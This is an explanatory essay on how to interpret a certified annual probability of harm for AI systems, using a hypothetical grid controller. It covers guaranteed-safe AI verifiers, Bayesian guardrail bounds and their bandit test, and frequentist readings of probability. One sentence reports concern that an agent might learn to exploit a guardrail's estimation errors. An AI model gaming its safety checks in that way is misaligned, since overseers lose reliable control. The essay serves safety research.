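# What "harm below one in a million per year" means for an AI system: frequency, propensity and degree-of-belief readings

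## What a certified annual probability of harm says and the ways to read it

A certified annual probability of harm is an upper limit on the probability that an AI system causes a specified kind of harm within one year. The developer computes the figure from a mathematical model of the world and attaches it to the system as part of a safety certificate. Nuclear and aviation regulators have used similar numerical targets for decades, and some AI researchers now want AI systems in dangerous roles to meet them too. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control of a system is below a strictly defined threshold. Russell compares this to the one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown that society accepts from nuclear power.

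The meaning of a certified annual probability of harm depends on what a probability is, and philosophers and statisticians disagree about that. Some take a probability to be a frequency, the share of cases in which an event occurs. Others take it to be a physical tendency or a degree of belief. The same certificate means something different under each reading, and different evidence would count against it.

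### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that would give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Russell co-wrote it with, among others, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. The paper argues that testers can find unsafe behaviour, but failing to find any does not show that there is none. For example, ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

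Testing can sometimes give an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That inference holds only under the same operating conditions, and these may change as other drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to behave more aggressively around them.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the number to come from an explicit model. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. The verifier needs the world model because whether an output harms anyone depends on what happens afterwards. Without it, the verifier could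 check only that certain inputs never lead to certain outputs.

The guarantee may be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification, or "a reliable and sound upper bound" on the probability of a violation, where "sound" means that the true value cannot exceed the bound. If neither is available, the definition allows an estimate of such a bound, which converges to the right value with more computing time but may be wrong when the verifier is stopped. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at level 1, methods that converge only in the limit at levels 6 and 7, and sound bounds at level 9, including full proofs, where the bound is zero. Two certificates could therefore both state "below one in a million" with guarantees of quite different strength.

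In the paper's appendix, π is the policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns the pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible set, such as the range from 0 to one in a million. Because the number depends on both π and m, it may change if the world model is replaced, even if the AI system stays the same.

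A world model may also supply a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something like this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification for every one of them. The certified figure is then an upper bound for the whole range, and the model may not give a single probability of harm.

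### One controller for one regional grid

Electricity supply is one use the proposal's supporters have in mind. Dalrymple, who directed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, wrote *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, in which at least eight people died. He argues that grid operators keep spare power plants running partly because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, and that an AI controller could balance supply and demand with less waste. A grid also suits the method because its safety limits are already explicit. According to *Assured autonomy* (2025), supply must equal demand, flows must respect thermal and voltage limits, and the system must stay stable through credible contingencies such as the loss of a line.

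Suppose a single AI controller runs a single regional grid, deciding from second to second which plants generate and when batteries charge. Its certificate puts the probability of a fatal blackout caused by the controller below one in a million per year.

The example, including its number, is hypothetical. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative risk bounds as a research goal but acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. ARIA has meanwhile changed the direction of its programme. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to mathematical tools and focuses first on cybersecurity, then on energy systems as the tools mature.

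The certificate's one sentence has four parts: an event, a model, a number and a unit of time.

The event is the harm that the specification forbids, and it counts once whether a blackout kills one person or eight. The words "caused by" require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the earlier version of the ARIA thesis, gives the example of a bound on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. Ammann keeps this do-nothing comparison. For a grid, the sensible comparison is with the same grid under its ordinary operators and automatic protections. If "nothing" instead meant that no one balanced supply and demand, the grid would soon fail by itself, and hardly any blackout would count as caused by the controller.

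The certified figure also depends on a mathematical model, which the sentence on the certificate does not mention. Dalrymple says the guarantee holds "so long as" the deployment is consistent with the model, and he would have the operators monitor the grid continuously for signs that it is not. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate in a footnote that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably satisfies its specification inside the model satisfies it in the real world over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step is one year and ε is one in 10,000, even a controller that is perfectly safe inside the model has a real-world guarantee of only 0.9999 for the year. That leaves room for a probability of harm a hundred times the certified figure. The paper recommends that a world model include its own uncertainty, and how that uncertainty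 affects the figure depends on how the verifier combines theories and data.

"Below one in a million" is a ceiling. The actual probability may be just under that or a thousand times smaller, so the certificate gives only an upper limit on how many fatal blackouts to expect.

The unit of a probability limit is easy to get wrong. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites an aviation limit per flight-hour and a British nuclear limit per plant-year. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), an authority sets an acceptable failure probability over a stated range of perturbations rather than over a period of time. For grid control, *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) bounds the probability that a single controller action leads to a voltage violation, so its unit is one step. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. At one in a million per step, it would average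 about 31 violations a year. Keeping the annual probability below one in a million would require a probability per step of about 3 in 100 trillion.

### Rate and probability

"One in a million per year" can mean a rate, which is an average number of events per unit of time, or the probability of at least one event in a year. Unlike a probability, a rate can be larger than 1.

Let λ be the rate per year and T the number of years. Cut the whole period into n short slices, and suppose that each slice has the same small probability λT/n of containing an event, regardless of what happened in the others. The probability that every slice passes quietly is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter. Whatever remains is the probability of at least one event:

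P(at least one event in T years) = 1 − exp(−λT)

| Rate per year | Probability within 1 year | Probability within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.004% |

For the grid controller, a rate of one in a million per year adds up to about one in 25,000 over forty years. Flood and storm planners know that larger probabilities add up in the same way. *Recurrence Interval Probabilities*, a table from California's emergency-services agency (Cal OES), gives a "100-year" event a 26% probability of occurring within 30 years and 39% within 50.

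For the smallest values in the table, a rate and a one-year probability are almost equal (for one in a million they differ by about half a trillionth). Writers switch freely between them, although a frequency and a chance are different kinds of thing. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes an American requirement for nuclear reactors as an "expected frequency" of core damage below 1 in 10,000 years. Dalrymple describes similar nuclear standards as a less than 1 in 10,000 "chance" of dangerous failure per year.

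The formula also assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate, which is known as the Poisson model. *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States*, a guide to seismic-hazard estimates, gives the example of a site that averages one sizeable earthquake a year. Under the Poisson model, the probability of at least one in a given year is 0.63. The guide compares this with a site that has long had exactly one such earthquake every year. The rate is the same, but an earthquake next year is close to certain.

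Blackouts could depart from the model in the other direction by clustering. If a single software fault tends to set off five fatal blackouts in a row, a one-in-a-million annual probability of at least one blackout corresponds to a rate of five in a million per year. Whatever the pattern, the probability of at least one event is never larger than the expected number of events. A limit on the rate therefore also limits the annual probability, but the reverse does not hold. In the grid example, the certified figure is the probability of at least one fatal blackout in a year.

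The forty-year figure also depends on a constant rate, and few people would promise that a region's weather, power plants and customers will stay as the model describes them for forty years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system could run for a limited period and then shut down or go into a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

### What the probability axioms leave open

All of these calculations follow from a few rules that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. No probability is less than zero. The probability that at least one of the possible outcomes occurs is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Kolmogorov extended the last rule to infinitely many mutually exclusive events, and that extension (countable additivity) is still controversial.

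The axioms of probability constrain the certificate a little. If a fatal blackout caused by the controller has probability one in a million this year, a year without one must have probability 0.999999. The probability that the year's first such blackout falls in winter and the probability that it falls in the rest of the year must add up to the annual figure, as 0.6 in a million and 0.4 in a million do. But a regulator who puts the annual probability at one in ten, and the probability of no such blackout at nine in ten, obeys the axioms equally well. The axioms let you calculate some probabilities from others, but the only values they fix by themselves are 1 for all outcomes together and 0 for none.

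The axioms of probability do not settle what a probability is. *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002, revised 2023), points out that normalised mass, length and area satisfy the same axioms. For example, each group of power lines in a region makes up some share of the lines' total length. No share is negative, the share for all the lines together is 1, and the share for two groups with no lines in common is the sum of their separate shares. These shares satisfy the axioms, but they don't measure how likely anything is.

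### Three readings of the certificate

On the *frequency* reading, the certificate means that, among all years of operation of some stated kind, fewer than one in a million contain a fatal blackout caused by the controller. This kind of year is the reference class, and the claim is not definite until someone chooses it.

On the *propensity* reading, the certificate means that the controller and the grid form a physical arrangement whose tendency to produce fatal blackouts is below one in a million per year. The arrangement has this tendency even if it runs for a single year and no one ever builds another. Propensity is one account of *chance*, which is probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone believes.

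On the *degree-of-belief* reading, the certificate expresses a credence, a level of confidence from 0 to 1. Someone with this credence is less confident that a fatal blackout will occur this year than that a blind draw from an urn of a million balls will pick the one marked ball.

Hájek divides probability slightly differently, into a physical concept, an agent's degree of confidence, and an epistemological concept that measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. Frequency and propensity are accounts of the physical concept. The degree-of-belief reading can fall under either of the other two, since a credence may be one person's actual confidence or the confidence that the evidence warrants.

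The founding documents of guaranteed safe AI use the language of all three readings. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to be able to mandate a "frequency per year" of adverse events of a given size. They define a sound bound as a bound on the "true probability" of failure, which sounds like chance. Their footnote about a faulty world model describes the result as what "we should believe" about the real world. Dalrymple's programme thesis describes tests that estimate a "propensity" of unsafe behaviour. This mixture is not a mistake, because the numbers often agree across readings. For k rare natural disasters in a record of τ years, *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events* (2012) finds that k/τ is the most likely rate under frequentist inference. It is also the most likely rate under Bayesian inference, which works with degrees of belief, given suitable starting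 weights. Two eruptions in fifty years therefore give 0.04 per year under both methods, though frequentists and Bayesians still disagree about what that number means.

### Three tests for an interpretation

To compare readings of probability, Hájek starts from three criteria that the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1966. *Admissibility* requires that the axioms of probability be true under the proposed meaning. *Ascertainability* requires that there be, at least in principle, some way to find out what the probabilities are. *Applicability* requires that probability serve as a guide to life, in Bishop Butler's phrase.

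Several leading interpretations fail the admissibility criterion because they violate countable additivity, and it is unclear whether some versions of propensity satisfy all the axioms. Hájek would not reject a reading for that alone, and would have us embrace it if it did a wonderful job on the other two criteria. For the grid, a failure of additivity would matter where the verifier adds up the probabilities of many separate routes to a blackout, because those sums depend on it.

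Hájek admits that the "in principle" in the ascertainability criterion is vague. Applied to the certificate, the criterion requires a method by which an auditor could discover whether the probability of a fatal blackout is below one in a million. Checking that the verifier's calculations are correct is not enough.

Applicability is the main test that separates probability from other quantities, because mass and length easily pass the other two. Hájek divides it into several demands. An interpretation should explain why more probable events generally happen more often than less probable ones, why someone who learns that one event is more probable than another ought to be more confident of it, and how probabilities bear on rational decisions. It should also make sense of how sciences such as quantum mechanics use probability. These demands matter in practice for the grid controller's certificate,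 because the regulator has to decide whether to license the machine and the residents have to decide how worried to be.

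## How the certified figure is computed from theories and data

A world model can contain several conflicting theories of how the grid works, and the verifier has to compute one figure from them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out the mathematics for this case in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high, so their formulas apply to one action in one context x. The same formulas work for the certificate if x stands for a year of operation under the controller.

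The calculation starts with a set of theories and a prior weight for each. Data turn the prior weights into posterior weights. Each theory has its own probability of harm, and the verifier combines these probabilities with the posterior weights to get the figure on the certificate.

### From prior to posterior

A theory, written τ, is a probability distribution over everything the system might observe. For the grid, a theory would give probabilities for tomorrow's demand, the voltage on each line and a power plant's response to an order from the controller.

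This example uses two invented theories. Under theory A, the controller is well suited to the grid, and the probability that it causes a fatal blackout is 1 in 100 million per year. Under theory B, the relays that disconnect overloaded lines share a hidden fault that the controller's way of routing power tends to trigger, and the probability is 1 in 10 per year.

The prior P(τ) is the weight of a theory before the data arrive (how to choose it is disputed). If D stands for the data, the posterior is

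P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P_τ(D) / Σ P(τ′) × P_τ′(D)

P_τ(D) is the probability of the observed data D under theory τ. The sum in the denominator runs over all the theories and makes the weights add up to 1. Each new observation therefore multiplies the odds between any two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under them.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A year without a fatal blackout has a probability of almost 1 under A and 0.9 under B, so each such year multiplies B's odds by 0.9. After ten such years, B still has a weight of about 26%. It takes about 110 of them to bring B's weight down to 0.000009.

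Other data can change the weights much faster if the theories disagree about how probable those data are. If B also implies that relays respond late to small disturbances, 17 prompt responses, each twice as probable under A, would lower B's weight more than the 110 years do. A single fatal blackout caused by the controller would multiply B's odds by ten million and raise its weight from 0.000009 to about 0.99.

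Data can't always distinguish between two theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with a theory about when the system records harm. While the records are correct, both theories give every record the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If an incident log starts omitting blackouts, the data will tend to favour the theory about the log.

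### When the data pick out the true theory

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under a few conditions, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1 with probability 1. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The theories must all be different, and it must be possible to list them one by one, even if the list never ends. The true theory must be on the list and have a prior weight above zero.

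The result follows from a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949, but the theorem gives no time by which the true theory must be ahead. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds for the true theory against a rival grows on average by the *relative entropy*, which measures how far apart the two theories' probability distributions are. If A is true, the blackout record alone raises its log odds against B by about 0.105 per year on average, so B takes 110 years to fade.

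The condition on the prior matters because the formula multiplies by the prior, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin. The prior gives half the weight to a coin biased towards heads, half to a coin equally biased towards tails, and nothing to the fair coin. Each head moves the log-odds one step towards the first theory, and each tail moves them one step back. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, which swings arbitrarily far in both directions infinitely often. The posterior puts nearly all its weight on one wrong theory, then on the other, and never settles.

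If the true theory is missing and one of the others is closest to it, Bengio and colleagues expect the weight to concentrate on that theory. Closeness is measured by relative entropy over all observations, and fatal blackouts are so rare that they barely affect it. A theory could therefore be closest because it forecasts demand and voltage very well and still be badly wrong about blackouts. Yu (2026) also warns, in the review *Towards Safe World Models*, that good predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe.

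### A chance inside each theory and a weight on each theory

The verifier now needs each theory's own probability of harm, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where H is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Multiplying each by the theory's posterior weight and adding up gives the model-averaged probability:

P(H = 1 | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

Suppose the data have left A and B with these weights:

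| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm per year | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999991 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| B | 0.000009 | 0.1 | 0.0000009 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.00000091 |

The average is about 9.1 in 10 million, which is below one in a million, so the controller gets its certificate. The chance is about 91 times lower than this under A and about 110,000 times higher under B. About 99% of the certified figure comes from B, so the figure is roughly B's weight divided by ten.

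The calculation multiplies two different kinds of probability. Theory B's 0.1 is the chance of a blackout if the relays have the fault. The fault is either there or not, and the weight of 0.000009 expresses how strongly the prior and the data together support the theory that it is there. An engineer could move the weight to nearly 0 or nearly 1 by inspecting the relays. If the fault turned out to be there, the chance of a blackout would stay at 1 in 10 until someone repaired the relays.

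Two certificates can state the same annual figure and still differ fourfold over forty years. If a certificate rests on a single theory that puts the chance of a fatal blackout at 9.1 in 10 million per year, the probability of at least one within forty years is about 1 in 27,000. For the mixture of A and B, which has the same annual figure, it is about 1 in 108,000. If B is true, a fatal blackout within forty years is almost certain, but B can add no more to the total than its weight. The usual formula for adding up years assumes a known constant rate, whereas A and B give different rates.

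### The cautious-theory bound

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, so the safe course is to act on the highest harm probability that any member gives, rather than on the average. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the rule also has to account for how plausible each one is.

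Their first bound uses the theory for which weight × chance of harm is largest. Under the conditions of the convergence result, after enough observations the true chance of harm is never higher than the chance under this cautious theory. This follows because, once the true theory has the largest weight, another theory can have a larger product only if its chance of harm is higher.

In the table, B has the larger product, so the cautious-theory bound is 1 in 10. A regulator who used this bound would refuse the controller that passed when the average was used.

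The bound can also drop suddenly. When B's weight falls below one in ten million, A becomes the theory with the larger product, and the bound goes from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million. This is not a problem if there are already enough data for the guarantee to hold, but the proof does not specify how much is enough.

Grid data are not independent draws, because hot days come in runs and the controller's own decisions affect what it observes next. For such data, Bengio and colleagues have a second bound. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories they keep.

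If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, this bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because unlucky data can lower the true theory's weight, but the probability that it ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. To choose α, someone has to assume a minimum prior weight for the true theory, which no one can yet identify.

Suppose the true theory started with a weight of one half. With δ at 1%, α can be just under 0.005. B's weight is then far too small for it to stay in the set, and the bound is 1 in 100 million. But the guarantee allows a 1% probability that this bound is wrong, which is ten thousand times the certificate's limit. With δ at one in a million, α has to be below 0.0000005, so B stays in the set and the bound is again 1 in 10.

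### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a *bandit*, a simulated gambling machine, with ten arms. Each arm had its own random set of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted toward the reward. Each pull of an arm gave a reward equal to the number of its features that counted, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a theory. The agent started with equal weights on all of them and updated the weights after every reward.

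The machine exploded if a single reward went above a limit, which the researchers set near the average reward they expected from the best arm. An agent that sought high rewards therefore also risked an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a threshold C.

One "cheating" guardrail used the true theory. It allowed almost no explosions when C was small but many at C = 0.1, because a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The guardrail that used the model-averaged probability had no explosions at small C. It had many at larger C, and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

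The second bound's results depended heavily on α. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often blew up. In between, it performed about as well as the plain average, though sometimes it had both more explosions and less reward than the average. The first bound, which assumes independent data, was about as restrictive as the second with a small α, although the data here weren't independent. The experiment therefore shows that a small α makes the agent safer but loses most of the reward, and it doesn't show that caution beats averaging.

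Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the second bound was at least as high as the true probability of an explosion. In theory, this frequency is at least 1 − α/P, where P is the prior weight of the true theory. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, that minimum is above zero only if α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the observed frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum, mostly because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

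The bandit is a much easier case than a grid because the true theory was on the list by construction and a computer can update 1,024 weights exactly. The 10,000 episodes contain at most 250,000 steps, too few to check a probability of one in a million.

### What a neural network adds

A realistic world model involves far too many theories for anyone to add up the denominator of the posterior formula. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact Bayesian induction is typically intractable, and they hope to use approximations instead. One is to train a neural network to generate theories at random, each with a probability roughly proportional to its posterior weight. Another, *sequential Monte Carlo*, keeps a large population of candidate theories and reweights them as data arrive. They expect both methods to converge on the true posterior with enough computation.

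Until then, the network outputs an estimate of the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues write as q(τ | D) to distinguish it from P(τ | D). In the simplest version, q puts all its weight on the most probable theory. For the grid, that is theory A, so the figure would be 1 in 100 million and the calculation would leave out the relay fault.

Sampling is better, but rare theories need a great many samples. Suppose the network is perfect and the verifier draws 10,000 theories from it. About 91% of the time, B never comes up and the figure is again 1 in 100 million. If B comes up once, the figure rises to about 1 in 100,000 and the controller fails. With a million draws, B comes up nine times on average. The controller fails if B comes up ten or more times, which happens in about four runs out of ten, so the certificate would still depend on the random seed.

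A real network also makes errors of its own. The controller passes only while B's weight is below 0.0000099, so an error in that weight of less than one in a million, too small to notice in ordinary predictions, could change the decision.

Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to correct the bound conservatively for a learned estimator's mistakes. They also worry that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit those mistakes. The cautious bounds have the same difficulty, because the cautious theory has to be searched for while the system runs. Bengio and colleagues expect the set of plausible theories in the second bound to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

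### What exists in late 2026

As of October 2026, no deployed AI system appears to carry a certificate with an annual probability of harm computed in this way. Engineers have built world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, but in those settings people know or control the operating conditions. For learned models, the work is still mostly a plan. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a vision of world models that are both learned and open to formal analysis, and gives early results on measuring how far a learned model departs from its environment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct".

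ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the most direct attempt to build the whole system. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why ARIA stopped the machine-learning part just before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He also said that ARIA would more likely than not have selected no team.

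Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Ammann is the director. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA also dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications, the part of the programme that might have produced something like the grid controller. According to the programme page under Ammann, the first-round projects will run to completion, and £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects. The call that opened in September 2026 is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, each under a stated threat model. Such a proof shows that code has a property if the stated assumptions hold. It needs no prior over theories and does not produce an annual probability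 of harm.

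## The figure as a frequency when there is only one deployment

The verifier calculated a figure of 9.1 in 10 million per year for the grid controller. If that figure is a frequency, an auditor could check it against records, given enough of them. But the only records would come from one controller on one grid, and that controller might run for forty years.

### Counting the years that happen

The simplest frequency reading is *actual* or *finite frequentism*. Hájek defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as the view that the probability of an attribute within a finite reference class is the share of members that actually have it. The English logician John Venn took this view in 1876, when he wrote about the proportion of boys and girls among births and concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

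If the class is the forty years that the controller runs, and the attribute is a fatal blackout that it causes, the share of years with the attribute can only be 0, 1/40, 2/40 and so on up to 1. The smallest nonzero share is 25,000 times the certificate's limit. A frequency of one in a million requires a class of at least a million years, and public electricity supply is less than 150 years old.

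On this reading, the certificate is true if the controller never causes a fatal blackout and false if it causes even one. Over forty years, "below one in a million" and "below one in fifty" are the same claim, because a single fatal blackout would already make the frequency one in forty. Suppose that the relays have the hidden fault of theory B, which gives a 1 in 10 chance of a fatal blackout each year. There is still about a 1.5% chance that none occurs in forty years, and an actual frequentist would then have to put the controller's probability of harm at zero.

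Dividing the time into shorter intervals doesn't help. Forty years contain about 1.26 billion seconds, so a single blackout gives a frequency of about 8 in 10 billion per second, which looks tiny but is still 1 in 40 per year.

*"Mises Redux" — Redux* (Hájek, 1996) gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. The one that matters most for the grid is the *problem of the single case*. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however it is weighted. A coin that is never tossed has no frequency of heads, and so under finite frequentism it has no probability of heads, although an unmeasured coin still has a diameter. The regulator has to license the controller before its first year. If the reference class contains only past years, it is empty then and the probability doesn't exist. If it also contains future years, the probability exists but no one can learn it until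 the controller retires.

More cases reduce the problem but don't remove it. Two tosses allow only the values 0, 1/2 and 1, and any coin tossed an odd number of times is biased by definition. A thousand tosses also count as one trial of a different experiment, tossing a coin a thousand times, which has only one result. In the same way, forty years of operation are one deployment. Hájek adds the case of a unique radioactive atom. In physics, its probability of decaying is spread smoothly over possible times, but if probability is actual frequency, it was certain to decay exactly when it did.

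The frequentist mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence. He held that we can say nothing about one person's probability of death, even if we know that person's health in detail, and that the phrase "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to a single person. This is no problem for a life insurer, which sells many policies and needs only the death rate of a class. But a regulator with one grid who accepted this view would have to conclude that the certificate is meaningless.

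Hájek accepts counting as a way to estimate probabilities but rejects frequency as a definition of probability, a position he calls "good methodology, bad analysis". A fair coin can land heads nine times in ten tosses, so the observed frequency can differ from the probability. An actual frequentist can't accept this, because on Venn's definition the frequency in those ten tosses is the probability.

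### An endless series of deployments

Von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach moved to infinite classes, partly to escape these problems. Write f_N for the share of the first N cases in which the event occurs. The probability is then the limit of this share:

p = lim f_N as N → ∞

This means that, for any margin, however small, the share eventually comes within that margin of p and stays there. Since no one can run an infinite series of trials, *hypothetical frequentism* defines the probability as the limit the share would have if the series went on for ever.

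A limiting frequency can be any number from 0 to 1, including one in a million, but it requires an infinite series that doesn't exist. We would have to imagine either that the controller runs forever on a grid that never wears out, or that someone installs the same controller on the same grid again and again without end, with fresh weather and demand each time. Hájek points out that supposing a coin is tossed forever may require breaking the laws of nature, and a regional grid would be much harder to keep running.

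The limit also doesn't depend on anything that could happen on the real grid. If the controller causes three fatal blackouts in forty years, the limit could still be zero, because three blackouts in infinitely many years is a frequency of zero, and if it causes none, the limit could still be one half. An auditor can therefore learn the actual frequency by waiting, but no amount of waiting would strictly constrain the hypothetical one.

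Hypothetical frequencies also violate countable additivity, the extension of the addition rule to infinitely many events. In an endless series of years, each individual year makes up a zero share of the series. These shares add up to 0, but all the years together make up the whole series, a share of 1.

### The order of the series

In 2009 Hájek followed up with fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism. One is that the limit depends on the order of the cases. Among the whole numbers in their usual order, the share of even numbers tends to one half. If even numbers instead fill only every fourth place, as in 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers tends to one quarter.

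Reordering also changes the limiting frequency for the grid. Suppose that in an endless series of years, the share with a fatal blackout tends to one in a million. The series then contains infinitely many years with a fatal blackout and infinitely many without one, so we can reorder it to put a blackout in every second place. The limit becomes one half, although the years themselves are the same.

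A frequentist can answer that years have a natural order, the order in time. Hájek's counterexample is a series of coin tosses on a train that shunts back and forth along an east–west track. The tosses could have a different limiting frequency when ordered from west to east than when ordered in time. The difficulty is worse for a series of deployments that never take place, because they have no dates and it isn't clear what would put one before another.

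Von Mises allowed probabilities only in a *collective*, an endless series that meets two conditions. The share of each outcome must have a limit, and that limit must stay the same in any endless subseries picked out by a rule that uses only position and earlier outcomes. The repeating series heads, tails, heads, tails fails, because the rule "take every odd-numbered toss" raises the limit for heads from one half to one. A series of grid years would also fail if a blackout in one year made another more likely in the next, because the rule "take every year that follows a blackout year" would pick out a subseries with a higher limit for blackouts.

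This condition applies to selections but not to rearrangements, so the order problem remains. It also fails to guarantee the randomness that von Mises wanted. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the permitted selection rules can be listed one by one, some collective for a fair coin has a share of heads that approaches one half only from above (Steeger 2022, *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*). A gambler who always bet on heads would be sure to come out ahead at some point and could then stop.

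Steeger answers the order problem by denying that the endless series has to exist, even hypothetically. He borrows the philosopher John Norton's distinction between an approximation, which describes a real system inexactly, and an idealisation, which is a second, possibly fictional system. A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which tends to 0 as r grows. Zero is a good approximation for very large spheres, but no infinite sphere exists to have that ratio. Steeger treats limits of frequencies in the same way. He defines a probability as a limiting value that comes within some chosen tolerance ε of the actual frequency in a finite class. The order of an infinite series then doesn't matter, because the definition doesn't require the series to exist.

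For a fair coin, Steeger suggests a tolerance of ε = 0.05. That is loose enough to keep the usual probability of one half, even though the statistician Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a tossed coin lands on the side it started from with a probability of about 0.51. We would have to give up one half only with a tolerance below 0.01 and about a quarter of a million tosses. Steeger admits that the tolerance brings in "a hefty subjective element" and that we have to choose one limit by convention from several that fit.

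This concession matters little for coins but a great deal for the grid. Suppose forty years pass without a fatal blackout, so the actual frequency is 0. With ε at 0.05, limits of one in a million and one in a hundred both fit the record. With ε at one in a million, only limits up to about that value fit, but a single blackout in the forty years would rule them all out, and the certificate would again depend on whether the controller had an accident. Steeger also allows physical laws and facts about the set-up to guide the choice of limit, as the symmetry of a coin does. For the grid, the choice would have to rest almost entirely on those laws and facts, with the record as a very loose check.

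### What the series would contain

Even if someone fixes the order of the installations, there may be no fact about what the endless series would contain. The controller will be installed once, and what would have happened in the second or the billionth installation depends on weather, demand and equipment failures that never occur. Even a fair coin, tossed endlessly, could land heads every time. That is very unlikely, but nothing about the coin rules it out, so it is hard to see why there must be one limiting frequency that the series *would* have.

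A frequentist will appeal to the strong law of large numbers here, but the law itself refers to probability. Under it, the share of successes in independent trials with the same probability p tends to p with probability 1. If probability is a limit of frequencies, "with probability 1" must also be explained in terms of frequencies, perhaps in an endless series of endless series, so the definition is circular or never ends.

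Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, nevertheless builds on this law. He thinks von Mises's version has had too much influence on philosophers and doesn't fit how frequentist statisticians draw conclusions from a statistical model. He instead looks for an empirical justification of the frequentist interpretation. That suits cases where data can test the model's assumptions, such as a constant failure rate and independence between years. Daily demand and voltage provide plenty of data for testing some assumptions of a grid model, but forty years with no fatal blackouts provide very little evidence on whether fatal blackouts are independent of one another.

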